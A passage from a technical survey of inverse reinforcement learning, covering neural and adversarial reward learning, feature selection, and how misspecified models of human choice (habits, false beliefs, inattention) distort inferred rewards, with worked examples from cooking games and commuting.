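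k(x, y) = v · exp(−½ Σ_k λ_k (x_k − y_k)²)

where v is the overall variance and λ_k is the relevance of feature k. If the distance to a police car has a relevance of 1, the rewards of two states have a correlation of 0.61 when their distances differ by one unit and about 0.01 when they differ by three. If the relevance is 0, the distance makes no difference to the reward.

The designer supplies the features and the demonstrations. The program learns the relevances together with the rewards at a selected set of states, and works out the reward everywhere else from the similarities. It does not alternate between features and reward but adjusts everything at once to maximise

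log P(demonstrations | reward) + log P(reward, relevances)

The second term favours simple rewards that depend on few features. An odd action can therefore count as noise if explaining it would make the reward too complicated.

In a grid world with coloured objects, the true reward was positive near both of two colours, negative near only the first and zero elsewhere. With 16 or more short example paths, the Gaussian process method consistently found rewards that led to behaviour as good as the true reward did, including in new grids. The conjunction method did worse because it returned an overly complex reward under which the demonstrator's occasional mistakes were optimal. However, those mistakes followed exactly the choice rule that the Gaussian process method assumes.

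Levine and colleagues also recorded people in a driving simulator. The people tried to drive as fast as possible, but at no more than double the speed of traffic when close to police. The new method again came closest to the intended behaviour, and it did about as well with human demonstrations as with synthetic ones. Levine and colleagues conclude that its model of suboptimal behaviour reasonably reflects how people fall short. The experiment supports this conclusion less strongly than it may seem, because the people were trying to carry out a policy that the researchers had defined, and the score measured how well the learned reward served that policy, not how well the model predicted the people's own actions, including their mistakes.

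Choi and Kim, in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2013), returned to combinations of yes-or-no features but put them inside Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian model. The designer supplies the simple features, and the program infers which combinations matter, how many there are and how much weight each has in the reward. In each round of sampling, the program chooses again whether to use each simple feature, whether to negate it and which combinations to put it in. It sometimes proposes a new combination, and then it adjusts the weights slightly. It is more likely to keep a choice that makes the demonstrations more probable.

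The prior over combinations is an Indian buffet process, which makes new combinations rarer as the program works through the list of simple features. With a rate of 1 and the 31 simple features of the highway test, the expected number of combinations under this prior is about 4.

The cook example shows why such a prior is necessary. If distance is the only feature, the ten trips have a probability of about 0.0067 at best. A feature that is true on exactly the two trips to the far pot can raise this to almost 1, making the trips nearly 150 times more likely. But if the program has 31 features unrelated to the cook's choice, each true on two random trips out of ten, there is a 50% chance that at least one will match the two far-pot trips by accident. More recordings would expose an accidental match, but not a mistake that the cook makes every time the same situation occurs, because the feature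 for that situation would keep matching.

In the grid world, Choi and Kim recovered the reward with 4 combinations, where the earlier conjunction method produced 21. Their method also did better than both earlier ones when the demonstrator acted at random 20% of the time. They then turned to real behaviour, 500 trips by 10 San Francisco taxis over a network of 20,531 road segments. The task was to predict the driver's route from the start and the destination:

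| Method | Turns predicted correctly | Route predicted correctly, by distance |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 77.1% | 32.9% |
| Weights set by counting features | 83.8% | 43.4% |
| Maximum-entropy IRL, simple features | 80.3% | 42.8% |
| Bayesian IRL, simple features | 85.0% | 46.9% |
| Choi and Kim, learned combinations | 86.3% | 48.7% |

This test is much closer to what a partner model has to do, because it measures how accurately each method predicts what people do. Learning the combinations improved accuracy on turns by a modest 1.3 percentage points over Bayesian IRL with the simple features. A crude count of how often drivers used each kind of road already beat maximum-entropy IRL. The comparison did not include a cloned policy, so it cannot show whether a reward was needed.

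The learned reward penalised highways more than primary streets. Choi and Kim attribute this to the short trips, which averaged 2.27 miles. If they are right, the highway weight partly reflects the sample of trips, and the model might wrongly keep drivers off the highway on a long journey.

### Neural rewards and adversarial training

All of these methods still need somebody to list the simple features. Wulfmeier and co-workers (2015) and Finn and co-workers (2016) replaced the weighted sum with a neural network that can take the raw state as its input, for example the positions of a robot's joints and the objects around it. The training follows the same principle as maximum-entropy IRL. The program plans with the current reward, samples some trajectories and changes each parameter of the network in proportion to

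average slope of the reward on demonstrations − average slope on sampled trajectories

Each update raises the reward of what the person did and lowers the reward of what the model would have done. It changes both the features, which are the inner layers of the network, and the way the last layer combines them. Wulfmeier's group reported that their method did about as well as the best methods on existing benchmarks and better on one with a more variable reward. Finn's group taught a real robot arm to place dishes and pour.

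Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, trains two networks against each other instead of trying to recover a reward. A discriminator estimates the probability D that a state and action came from the demonstrations rather than from the learner. The learner then uses reinforcement learning with a reward such as −log(1 − D), which is high where its behaviour resembles the person's. Training alternates between these two steps.

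Suppose the learner in the example of the cook with two pots starts by using each pot half the time. The best discriminator gives the near pot D = 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5), or 0.62, and the far pot 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5), or 0.29. The rewards are then 0.96 and 0.34, so the learner shifts towards the near pot. Once it uses the near pot 80% of the time, D is 0.5 and the reward is 0.69 for both pots. The policy now matches the cook's, but the reward no longer favours either pot, so nobody could use it to predict what the cook would do in another kitchen.

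Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), by Fu, Luo and Levine (2018), keeps the preference by giving the discriminator a fixed form:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π)

Here π is the probability that the learner takes the action, and the discriminator can adjust only f. When the learner matches the cook and D is 0.5, exp(f) must equal π, so f is log 0.8 for the near pot and log 0.2 for the far one. The difference is 1.39, or 0.46 for each of the 3 extra steps, which is the same penalty that maximum-entropy IRL finds. In longer tasks, f also reflects what an action leads to later. AIRL therefore splits f into a reward for the state and a term that cancels out over time, like the bonus for stepping up to a pot. Recovering the reward this way again depends on the person being a noisy maximiser.

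### When the reward can explain any behaviour

A sufficiently flexible reward turns IRL into imitation. The player who gets a point for each habitual action was an example with exact maximisation, and the equations of maximum causal entropy provide one with noisy maximisation. Take any policy π that gives every action some probability, and set the reward to

R(s, h) = log π(h | s)

If V is zero in every state, Q(s, h) equals log π(h | s). The exponentials of these values add up to 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero, so V is zero, as assumed, and the model's predicted policy is π. Every such policy is therefore exactly what noisy maximisation of some reward would produce. Searching all rewards for the one that makes the demonstrations most likely is the same as searching all policies, which is what behaviour cloning does.

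If a player fetches a dish 90% of the time and an onion otherwise, IRL can assign a reward of −0.11 to the dish and −2.30 to the onion, the natural logs of the two probabilities. In their GAIL paper, Ho and Ermon similarly proved that if nothing restricts or penalises the reward, IRL followed by reinforcement learning produces a policy that takes each action in each state as often as the demonstrator did.

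Rewards that depend only on the state are less flexible. Suppose a waiting player faces a counter and keeps pressing "up" against it instead of "stay". Both actions leave the kitchen unchanged, so any reward for states gives them the same value and the model predicts them equally often. A larger network would not change this, because the reward does not take the action as an input.

Short lists of features, priors that favour few combinations and smooth Gaussian processes all restrict the reward further. Levine and colleagues note that they could maximise their likelihood without such a restriction, but that the resulting reward would probably have no meaningful structure and would not carry over to new environments.

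### Choosing a few features from many

*Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki, 2024) tries to restore the restriction without returning to hand-chosen features. The candidate features are the state variables and all their squares and pairwise products. For a pole balanced on a cart, 4 variables give 14 candidates. A policy that matches the averages of all the candidates also matches the mean and covariance of the states in the demonstrations.

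Under the maximum-entropy choice rule, the log-probability of a trajectory is its reward minus a constant, so a feature that belongs in the reward should help to predict which trajectories are common. The method uses this to select among the candidate features. It estimates how common each trajectory is from how densely the recorded states cluster around it. It then ranks the features by how strongly they correlate with this estimate, keeps the highest-ranked ones and learns their weights with maximum-entropy IRL.

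On the pole task, where the highest possible score is 500, the selected features led to a score of 455, compared with 115 for all 14 features and 93 for the best hand-picked set. On two other tasks, selecting features made little difference compared with using all of them, but it gave a simpler reward.

Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection*, extended the method to third-order terms and tested it on four simulated walking robots. The rewards had 10 to 20 parameters, compared with 609 for the networks in GAIL and AIRL, and led to higher scores on all four:

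| Method | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Hopper | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 2,186 | 872 | 628 | −389 |
| AIRL | 5,264 | 1,856 | 1,289 | −1,189 |
| Selected features | 5,514 | 3,108 | 2,110 | 2,236 |
| Demonstrator | 6,806 | 4,242 | 2,901 | 1,970 |

Baimukashev and colleagues attribute the advantage to the small number of parameters, since adversarial methods need a lot of data. A short list of weights is also easy to edit. The researchers made the HalfCheetah robot run faster or slower by changing one weight.

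But the demonstrators in both studies were programs trained by reinforcement learning on the true reward, so they maximised a reward by construction. Here the choice rule determines the features as well as their weights, because the method assumes that people more often do what they find more rewarding. If a player often waits in one corner out of habit, the features of that corner will pass the test as well as something the player values.

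### Asking people for the features

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, object that demonstrations are a poor way to teach features. A person might guide a robot arm holding a cup around a laptop to keep liquid away from the laptop. From that one demonstration, the robot could equally conclude that the person wants the cup upright or likes curved paths, because the demonstration shows only the combined effect of everything the person cares about. It also gives little information about states that a good path avoids, such as those where the cup is directly above the laptop.

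They therefore ask the person to teach each feature separately through feature traces. For the distance to the laptop, the person places the arm directly above it, where the feature is strongest, and moves the arm away until the distance feels comfortable. The person supplies no numbers, only an order, since the feature should decrease along the trace. A neural network φ learns from pairs of states on the trace, using

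probability that s has more of the feature than s′ = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

A trace of 31 states, the average length in the experiments, provides 465 pairs of states. A second term in the training objective encourages all traces to start at the same high value and end at the same low one. After learning the features, the robot needs only a few demonstrations to learn their weights by maximum-entropy IRL.

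In one set of experiments, an expert taught a real robot arm rewards made up of one, two or three features. The robot received up to 10 traces per feature plus one, two or three demonstrations. The comparison method, a neural reward learned from raw positions, received up to 10, 20 or 30 demonstrations, which contained more data overall. Learning the features separately gave a reward closer to the true one. The neural reward produced equally good behaviour in the task with a single simple feature, but worse behaviour with two or three.

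Twelve people with technical backgrounds who were new to the method then taught three features in a simulator. Their features were much closer in quality to an expert's than to random ones. When the robot was missing just one feature, learning it from these novices still led to better rewards than the neural method, even though that method used expert demonstrations on the real robot. When all the features came from novices, the advantage was no longer reliable. Bobu and colleagues suspect this was because of the simulator, where people had to drag a robot arm through three dimensions with a mouse. They also note that they told people which features to teach, so it remains open whether people can teach features they care about but have not put into words.

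Feature traces relax the assumption of a maximising person in one respect, because to give a good trace a person has to put states in the right order but doesn't have to perform the task well. The method still learns the weights from demonstrations using a Boltzmann choice rule, and it needs a partner who is willing to stop and teach.

### A missing feature or a mistake

The robot also needs to detect when a feature is missing, and Bobu and colleagues use the Boltzmann parameter β for this. When the person pushes the arm to correct it, the robot compares the effort of the push with the least effort that would have changed the known features by the same amount. If the person used far more effort than necessary, β is low, and the robot infers that the push was about a feature it lacks and asks for feature traces.

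We would equally expect a low β from a person who knows what they want but pushes clumsily. The best fit is also β = 0 for the player who always goes for the dish when an onion would be worth more. If a robot asked this player for the missing feature, it would be asking about something that does not exist.

Methods that construct features from demonstrations alone cannot check a feature with the person, so they may add one that is not part of the person's reward. Suppose a player tends to forget a finished soup when it is behind them. A model with a few simple features fails to predict this, and the player seems unreliable. If the model can also use conjunctions of features, it can learn a negative reward for collecting a soup that is behind the player. Its predictions improve, and they remain good as long as the player keeps forgetting in the same situations. But the model also predicts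 that the player will still avoid the soup if the agent points at it. The agent therefore misses the best way to help, since a reminder would send a forgetful player straight to the pot.

A method has to change the choice rule to separate the two explanations. *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (Levine and Koltun, 2012) makes one such change, independently of how the reward represents features. It requires demonstrations to be only locally optimal, meaning that no small adjustment to the path would improve it. A player who takes the long way round a counter, but walks that route efficiently, meets this condition, so the model can explain the path without a false dislike of the short route. The condition does not cover a player who repeatedly walks one step past the pot and turns back, since a small adjustment would remove the detour.

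## What reward inference gets wrong when the person is not maximising

Inverse reinforcement learning can infer the wrong reward, which misstates what the person wants, or mispredict what the person will do, and either failure can occur without the other. The model that inferred a dislike of soups behind the player, for instance, had a wrong reward but predicted well. An agent that already has the task's reward can use such a model as long as the predictions stay accurate, but an agent that has to learn the team's goal from the person can't.

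### When "no reward explains this person" is a real claim

Any policy that always takes the same action in the same state is optimal for some reward, as in the earlier example of the player who earned a point for each habitual action. So the claim that no reward explains a person is meaningful only if the designer restricts the features the reward can use, how much of the past it can depend on, or the choice rule.

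Rock, paper, scissors shows why the choice rule matters. If a player maximises reward exactly, playing all three moves equally often is optimal only when the moves are equally good, and then always playing rock is optimal too. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) points out that no reward therefore makes the even mixture the only optimal policy. If the player instead follows the Boltzmann rule, a reward of zero for every move predicts exactly that mixture.

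*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) uses the task "always go in the same direction" to show why memory matters. Suppose a player carries dishes round a central counter and keeps to whichever direction they started in. Because the player sometimes goes clockwise and sometimes anticlockwise, a reward that depends only on the current state and action has to make both directions optimal everywhere. Turning back at random is then optimal too, although this player never does it. The paper examines three ways of specifying a task and finds cases in each that no reward of this kind can express. It also gives efficient algorithms that check whether a suitable reward exists and, if so, return one.

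A designer can solve the problem at the counter by adding the direction of the last step to the state and rewarding the player for continuing in that direction. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, note that the state can include the whole history, so any behaviour that depends on the past can be written as an ordinary policy. But then no state recurs within an episode. With six possible actions at each step, one player's actions alone can produce 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, different histories in ten steps, and a reward that fits the recorded histories gives no guidance about the others.

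### Partners who remember, adapt and form expectations

A cook strictly alternates between a pot 2 steps away and one 5 steps away, so anyone who remembers the last trip can predict the next one perfectly. If the state leaves out the last trip, maximum-entropy IRL gives each pot a probability of one half and infers a penalty of zero per step. The prediction is wrong, and the inferred reward may be too, since the cook could dislike walking and alternate for some other reason.

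People who adapt cause a similar problem. Suppose a player takes a corridor on four of the first five trips, keeps running into the agent there, and avoids the corridor on the next five. A single policy fitted to all ten trips gives the corridor a probability of 40%, which is too low for the start of the episode and too high for the end. A reward fitted to the same trips shows a mild dislike of the corridor, although the player avoided it because of what they had learned about the agent, not because their tastes had changed.

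This knowledge matters because the person's best action depends on what they expect the agent to do. If ρ̂(a | s) is the probability that the person assigns to the agent's action a, the value of the person's action h is

Q(s, h) = Σ_a ρ̂(a | s) · Q(s, h, a)

where Q(s, h, a) is the return if the person does h and the agent does a. For example, let the corridor be worth 4 if the agent stays out and −6 if both enter, and let the way round be worth 0. If the person thinks the agent will enter with probability q, the corridor is worth 4 − 10q on average, so they should use it only when q is below 40%.

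Suppose the agent never enters the corridor, but the person is used to human partners, estimates q at 50%, and goes round. A modeller who puts the agent's real behaviour into the transition function sees the person turn down a guaranteed gain of 4, and infers that they dislike the corridor by at least that much. The resulting model correctly predicts that the person will go round until they notice that the corridor is always free. They then start using it, but the model still predicts that they will go round.

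In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A method that assumes the person knew it was closed infers that they wanted a walk. With two players, the agent itself can cause this error. Training a best response to a partner model changes the agent's behaviour, so the people it works with may expect something different from it than the recorded players expected of each other.

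### A commuter with a habit

*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* opens with a commuter who takes route A to work four days running, although route B is better. To put numbers on this, suppose the rewards are −2 for A, −1 for B and −3 for C, depending only on length, and β is 1. The Boltzmann rule then gives

P(A) = e⁻² / (e⁻² + e⁻¹ + e⁻³) = 24.5%

This prediction is the same on day five as on day one. Four trips by route A have a probability of only about 0.4% under the model, but they don't change the prediction, because the rule calculates each choice from the current state and the fixed rewards. Adjusting β doesn't help much either. A's reward lies midway between the other two, so the probability of choosing A is 1 / (1 + e^β + e^−β), which is never more than a third.

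The modeller could refit the reward instead. Raising the reward for A always makes the four trips more likely, so without a prior there is no best value. Suppose a prior stops the fit when the reward for A reaches 1.3, which gives A a probability of 90%. The prediction for day five is now good, but the fitted reward for A is 3.3 higher than its length would suggest. If A is the only route through a park, a model with a feature for parks will assign the extra 3.3 to the park.

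Then A closes for roadworks and a new route, D, opens. D also goes through the park, and its length alone would give it a reward of −2.5. The refitted model adds the 3.3 for the park and gives D a probability of 84%. But if the commuter took A purely out of habit and now chooses by length, the probability of D is 16%.

The simplest cloned policy counts the recorded trips on each route, starting each count at one so that no route has a probability of zero. On day five it gives A a probability of (4 + 1) / (4 + 3) = 5/7, or 71%. It doesn't infer what the commuter likes, but it has no basis for predicting D. If the modeller also gave D a starting count of one, D would have the same probability whether it was a short cut or a long detour.

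| Model | Route A on day five | Reward for A | Route D after A closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann, fixed rewards | 24.5% | −2 | 16% |
| Boltzmann, refitted reward | 90% | 1.3 | 84% |
| Counts | 71% | none | no information |

The four trips could mean that the commuter loves the park or that A was a habit. If the commuter loves the park, the refitted model is right on day five and afterwards. If A was a habit, the refitted model is right only on day five, and the fixed rewards are right only afterwards.

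### Good predictions from a wrong reward

Knowing what a team is trying to achieve can be of little use in predicting its members' next steps. In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, a Boltzmann model given the true reward of the *Overcooked* task predicted recorded human players' actions no better than random guessing in any of three kitchens. A model trained by behaviour cloning did far better.

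Steinhardt and Evans describe a person who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts their behaviour correctly on 99% of the days. A model that includes the goal could be right on all 100 days, but a few small errors about how the work leads to the goal would bring its accuracy below 99%. A method that chooses models by predictive accuracy may then select the wrong reward.

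One objection is that the person's behaviour includes how they work as well as whether they work, and that this extra detail would reveal the goal. Steinhardt and Evans accept that this is reasonable, but they give a counterexample from language modelling to show that a more realistic account of what produces behaviour does not always predict it better. Linguistic theory describes sentences as trees, yet models that treated text as a plain sequence of words predicted the next word better than models built on trees.

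Both failures occur in their example of Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious paper and does it on the last one. The work has a reward of −1, and the reward for finishing falls slightly each day, so a rational person would do it on the first day or not at all. After Alice has waited six days, a model that allows only for random noise assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the paper. When she finishes it, the model treats the whole sequence as noise, and its estimate of the reward returns roughly to where it began. A model that also allows for procrastination never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

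### Why behaviour alone cannot separate reward from choice rule

Watching the commuter for longer would help to tell a habit from a love of parks if the modeller knew how the commuter's reward and habits lead to choices. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a modeller who does not know this. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, a function that turns any reward into a policy and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. The planner need not resemble maximisation. The modeller sees the policy π = p(R) and has to work out both p and R.

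Every reward fits the observed policy π, because one possible planner produces π whatever the reward is. For example, at least three explanations fit a commuter who always takes route A. The reward could be zero, with a planner that takes A regardless. It could be 1 for taking A, with a planner that picks the highest immediate reward. Or it could be −1 for taking A, with a planner that picks the lowest. All three predict route A every day, but the commuter is indifferent to it in the first, likes it in the second and dislikes it in the third.

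Cao and colleagues showed that recording people in several environments can resolve ambiguity about the reward when the choice rule is known. This may not help if the rule is unknown, because a planner that ignores the reward can also reproduce the behaviour in each new environment.

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest program that generates it. Any pair that fits must contain the information in π, because applying p to R produces π. The three explanations above need only π and a few further instructions, so they are close to the shortest possible. Reversing the sign of the true reward, and having the planner treat every reward as its negative, gives a pair about as short as the true one, but in which the person consistently achieves the opposite of what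 they want.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that any explanation people would find reasonable is much longer. It would have to specify, for example, why an irrelevant number influences what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture that rests largely on findings from psychology. The problem of the reversed sign doesn't depend on it. That problem requires only a programming language in which reversing signs takes little code, which is a mild requirement.

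The argument assumes that the observer already knows π completely, so it concerns wrong rewards, not wrong predictions. An agent with the task's reward could use any of the explanations as a partner model in the environment where π was observed. But the consequences can be severe for an agent meant to serve the person's own goal. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever the agent does, there is some reward that fits π under which its loss is at least half the largest possible.

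They do not conclude that the task is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and these judgements often agree, so people must share assumptions that go beyond observation and simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. One such assumption in the commuter example was that, without the habit, the commuter would choose by length. In most IRL methods, the choice rule serves as the normative assumption, which leaves the question of how accurate that rule has to be.

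### Which wrong choice rules do no harm

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answer this exactly for the standard choice rules. Let f be the rule the method assumes and g the rule the person follows. If R* is the person's true reward, then with unlimited data the method arrives at a reward R_h for which

f(R_h) = g(R*)

The rule f tolerates g if R_h is always equivalent to R*. Skalse and Abate consider two standards of equivalence. The weaker requires both rewards to have the same optimal policies, and the stricter requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

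| Assumed choice rule | Mismatches that preserve the optimal policies | Mismatches that preserve the full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Exact maximisation | None | None |
| Boltzmann | Any rule that gives every action some probability and the best actions the highest | A wrong β only |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, with no simple description | A wrong weight on randomness only |

Under the weaker standard for the Boltzmann rule, the method recovers a reward with the right optimal policies if the best actions are the most frequent ones in every state, whatever pattern the person's mistakes follow. The commuter doesn't meet this condition, because A is the most frequent choice and B is the best. Nor does the player who always goes for the dish when an onion would be worth more. A systematic mistake therefore harms the inferred goal once it is at least as common as the right action.

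*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* argues from its results in *Overcooked* that if the Boltzmann rule cannot explain people's behaviour when the reward is known, nobody will be able to infer the correct reward from that behaviour alone. Skalse and Abate's result suggests that this claim is too strong. A person who slips with a fixed probability, however much reward the slip loses, does not follow the Boltzmann rule, yet a method that assumes the rule still identifies the best actions.

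An inferred reward may fit a person's choices and still mispredict what they do when the options change. Suppose a player has three options worth 3, 2 and 1, and takes the best one 90% of the time and each of the others 5%. Fitting the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 gives the best option a reward ln(0.90/0.05), or about 2.9, higher than the other two, which get equal rewards. If the best option becomes unavailable, the model predicts an even split between the remaining two, but the player will mostly take the one worth 2.

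None of the standard rules is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong transition function, even by the weaker standard. A modeller who misjudges what the person expects the agent to do is using the wrong transition function, as in the corridor example.

### How much damage a small mismatch can do

The 2022 results only classify a reward as equivalent or not. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a nearly correct discount factor can still lead to a reward that is not nearly correct, contrary to what Skalse and Abate had expected. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies in the same order. If there is any error in the discount factor or the transitions, however small, they cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5, and two rewards that far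 apart have almost nothing in common.

In the earlier example, a bonus for stepping up to a pot is cancelled by a loss on leaving it. Demonstrations cannot rule out a bonus as large as 1,000 points, but the bonus and the loss cancel exactly for only one discount factor. If the model assumes 0.98 and the person's discount factor is 0.99, each visit to the pot leaves over 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 points, which is half the value of a soup. For any gap between the two discount factors, a larger bonus leaves more points over.

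A designer would hardly consider a reward with such a bonus, and a prior that favours simple rewards would give it a very low probability. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, as long as the restriction does not exclude the true reward.

Skalse and Abate also prove that under any continuous choice rule, including the Boltzmann rule, a tiny change in the observed policy can lead to a very different inferred reward. For example, a cook who finds the near pot very slightly better might use it 50.1% of the time, and one who finds it very slightly worse might use it 49.9% of the time. A sampling error of 0.2 percentage points would reverse the inferred preference, even though the two opposite rewards predict almost the same behaviour. Skalse and Abate are mainly concerned with learning what people want, and they note that a method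 used only for imitation does not need people's true reward.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) begin with a worst case but reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They measure how far the model is from the person by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(person's probability / model's probability) over the person's actions. It is 0 for a perfect model. For a commuter who always takes A, it is ln(1/0.245), or 1.41, under the model with fixed rewards.

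Their worst case applies to any task with continuous actions and any set of recordings. For any limit on divergence from the assumed model of the person, however small, there is a possible person who stays within that limit in every state and for every reward, but whose inferred reward parameters have a squared error more than half the largest possible. This holds even if every recorded action is the one the person was most likely to take.

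In an example from Hong and colleagues, actions are numbers between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ determines whether low or high numbers earn more. If the one recorded action is 0.9, the Boltzmann rule implies a high θ. But a person might follow that rule except when θ is below 0.001, where they choose numbers almost exactly equal to 0.9 a billion times more often than the rule predicts. For this person, the recorded action implies a θ near zero. If the range of favoured numbers is only 10⁻¹² wide, it accounts for less than one action in a thousand, so the divergence stays small. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely in practice, because the deviation has to fall exactly on the recorded actions.

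Their positive result needs an assumption called strong log-concavity. As the reward parameters change, the log-probability of each action must follow a curve that bends downwards everywhere, by at least some amount c. Roughly, an action that has become less attractive as a parameter rises cannot become more attractive again as it rises further. Under this assumption,

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) · average divergence

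where the average is over the states that the person visits. Halving the divergence halves the bound, so a better model of the person gives a better guarantee about the reward.

The assumption excludes some of the people who matter most here. If a commuter takes A whatever the rewards are, the log-probability of A is a flat line with no bend at all, so the bound does not apply. The bound can also be very loose. For a wrong discount factor, Hong and colleagues show that the divergence is at most

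2nR_max · |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂))

where n is the number of actions and R_max the largest reward. With 6 actions, rewards of up to 20 and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, this comes to 12,000, compared with 1.41 for the commuter.

This result is compatible with Skalse and Abate's. Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one reward fits the data best, which excludes the bonuses that cancel out. They also measure errors by the squared distance between parameters. Skalse and Abate object that this distance can be large between rewards that rank all policies identically, such as a reward and 100 times that reward, and tiny between small rewards that rank policies in opposite orders.

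The experiments support the hopeful view for milder biases. In three grid worlds, simulated people chose between a distant goal of unknown value and a nearer waypoint worth 1. Some underestimated how often their moves would go astray, and others were short-sighted. For both biases, small divergences led to small errors in the inferred value of the goal. Hong and colleagues found the same in the game *Lunar Lander*, where the unknown reward parameter was the position of the landing pad. They also simulated people still learning this game by stopping a program's training early. But each simulated learner had a fixed policy, so the experiment did not test a partner who changes while the agent watches.

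For a test with human data, Hong and colleagues recorded 10 people playing *Lunar Lander*. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers fitted a cloned policy to the pooled recordings and treated it as the true human policy. They then inferred the landing pad's position using models that mixed this policy with a near-optimal one in varying proportions. The error in the inferred reward shrank as the cloned policy's share of the mix grew.

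Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite similar findings by Chan and co-workers, who found large errors in the inferred reward when the assumed choice rule was wrong, and smaller errors as the rule improved. The *Lunar Lander* test is encouraging but fairly easy, because each step moved the model directly towards the correct answer and there was only one number to infer. A designer who replaces the Boltzmann rule with a theory of human error has no guarantee that the change will bring the model closer to the correct answer.

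## Reward-based models that allow for systematic error

Somebody who keeps making the same mistake may still have a goal, and the goal helps to predict what they will do in new situations. Several groups have therefore kept the reward and changed the choice rule. Noisy maximisation, as before, relies on the value of each action:

Q(s, h) = R(s, h) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, h) V(s′)

Systematic errors can enter this calculation when the person has the wrong idea of T, overlooks part of s, or stops adding up rewards after a few steps. A designer who doesn't want to guess the type of error can try to learn the whole calculation from data. The designer can also apply the Boltzmann rule to policies instead of actions, so that the modelled person tends to repeat mistakes.

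### Wrong beliefs about what actions do

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) assume in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* that people act almost optimally for the world as they imagine it. Their model replaces T, which describes what each action actually leads to, with T̂, which describes what the person thinks it leads to. The *Lunar Lander* players who misjudged gravity would fit this description.

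The method reverses the usual problem by starting with tasks whose rewards are known and inferring T̂, the transitions the person believes in. It searches for the T̂ that makes the recorded actions most likely, while penalising Q values that break the equation above when T̂ replaces T. Ordinary IRL can then use T̂ to infer the person's reward in other tasks.

The earlier corridor example shows how modelling false beliefs can improve predictions. The corridor was worth 4 if the agent stayed out and −6 if both players entered, so a player who thought the agent would enter with probability q valued it at 4 − 10q. The way round was worth 0. If the player takes the corridor 27% of the time and β is 1, then 4 − 10q = −1, so q is 50%. In fact, the agent never enters. A modeller who assumes the player knows this can fit the same behaviour with a dislike of the corridor worth −5. The two models make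 different predictions if the corridor is widened so that meeting the agent there is worth 0 instead of −6. The corridor is then worth 2 to a player with q = 50%, so the model with false beliefs predicts that the player will take it 88% of the time, while the model with the dislike still predicts 27%.

A single training task is not enough to identify the beliefs, because the person's behaviour could also be explained by a belief that every action leads straight to the goal. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks with different goals. They also try restricting T̂ to outcomes that some available action could produce, as if the person had merely mixed up the controls. In a simulated grid world, IRL with the learned beliefs recovered accurate rewards from people with false beliefs, while standard IRL did not. Learning beliefs and rewards together worked better than chance but much worse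 than learning the beliefs first. This fits Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that behaviour alone cannot separate beliefs from rewards.

Twelve people then played *Lunar Lander*, with nine landing sites serving as separate tasks. The program inferred that they played as if the game ran more slowly than it did. After each key press, it used this inference to work out where the player expected the lander to go, and chose the action that would take it there. With this help, players landed successfully significantly more often and crashed significantly less. On a scale from 1 to 7, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

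Reddy and colleagues take this success as evidence that the inferred beliefs were accurate, but the evidence is indirect. Players with slow reactions would also play as if the game were slower, even if they understood the physics perfectly. The assistance reduced the lander's average speed by 30%, which would help these players too. Reddy and colleagues also suggest that people who know the real physics may plan with a simpler version to save effort. Which explanation is correct makes little difference to predictions in the same game, but it matters if an agent is meant to help players by explaining the physics.

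### Overlooking part of the scene

A person can also understand how everything works and still plan as if some of it weren't there. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model a driver who picks a set C of objects to pay attention to and then plans optimally as if nothing else existed. The driver picks C with

probability of C ∝ exp(V(C) − |C| + Σ_i λ_i φ_i(C))

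V(C) is the return from following the resulting plan in the real world, and |C| is the number of objects in the set, which represents the effort of attending to them. φ_i(C) counts the objects of type i, such as patches of ice, and λ_i is the driver's bias towards noticing that type. A negative λ_i means the driver tends to ignore it.

Suppose noticing the agent in a kitchen improves a player's plan by 2.5 points. Subtracting 1 for the effort leaves a net gain of 1.5, so an unbiased player notices the agent 82% of the time. With a bias of −3 against noticing, this falls to 18%. But if noticing the agent improved the plan by 10 points, even the biased player would notice it 99.8% of the time.

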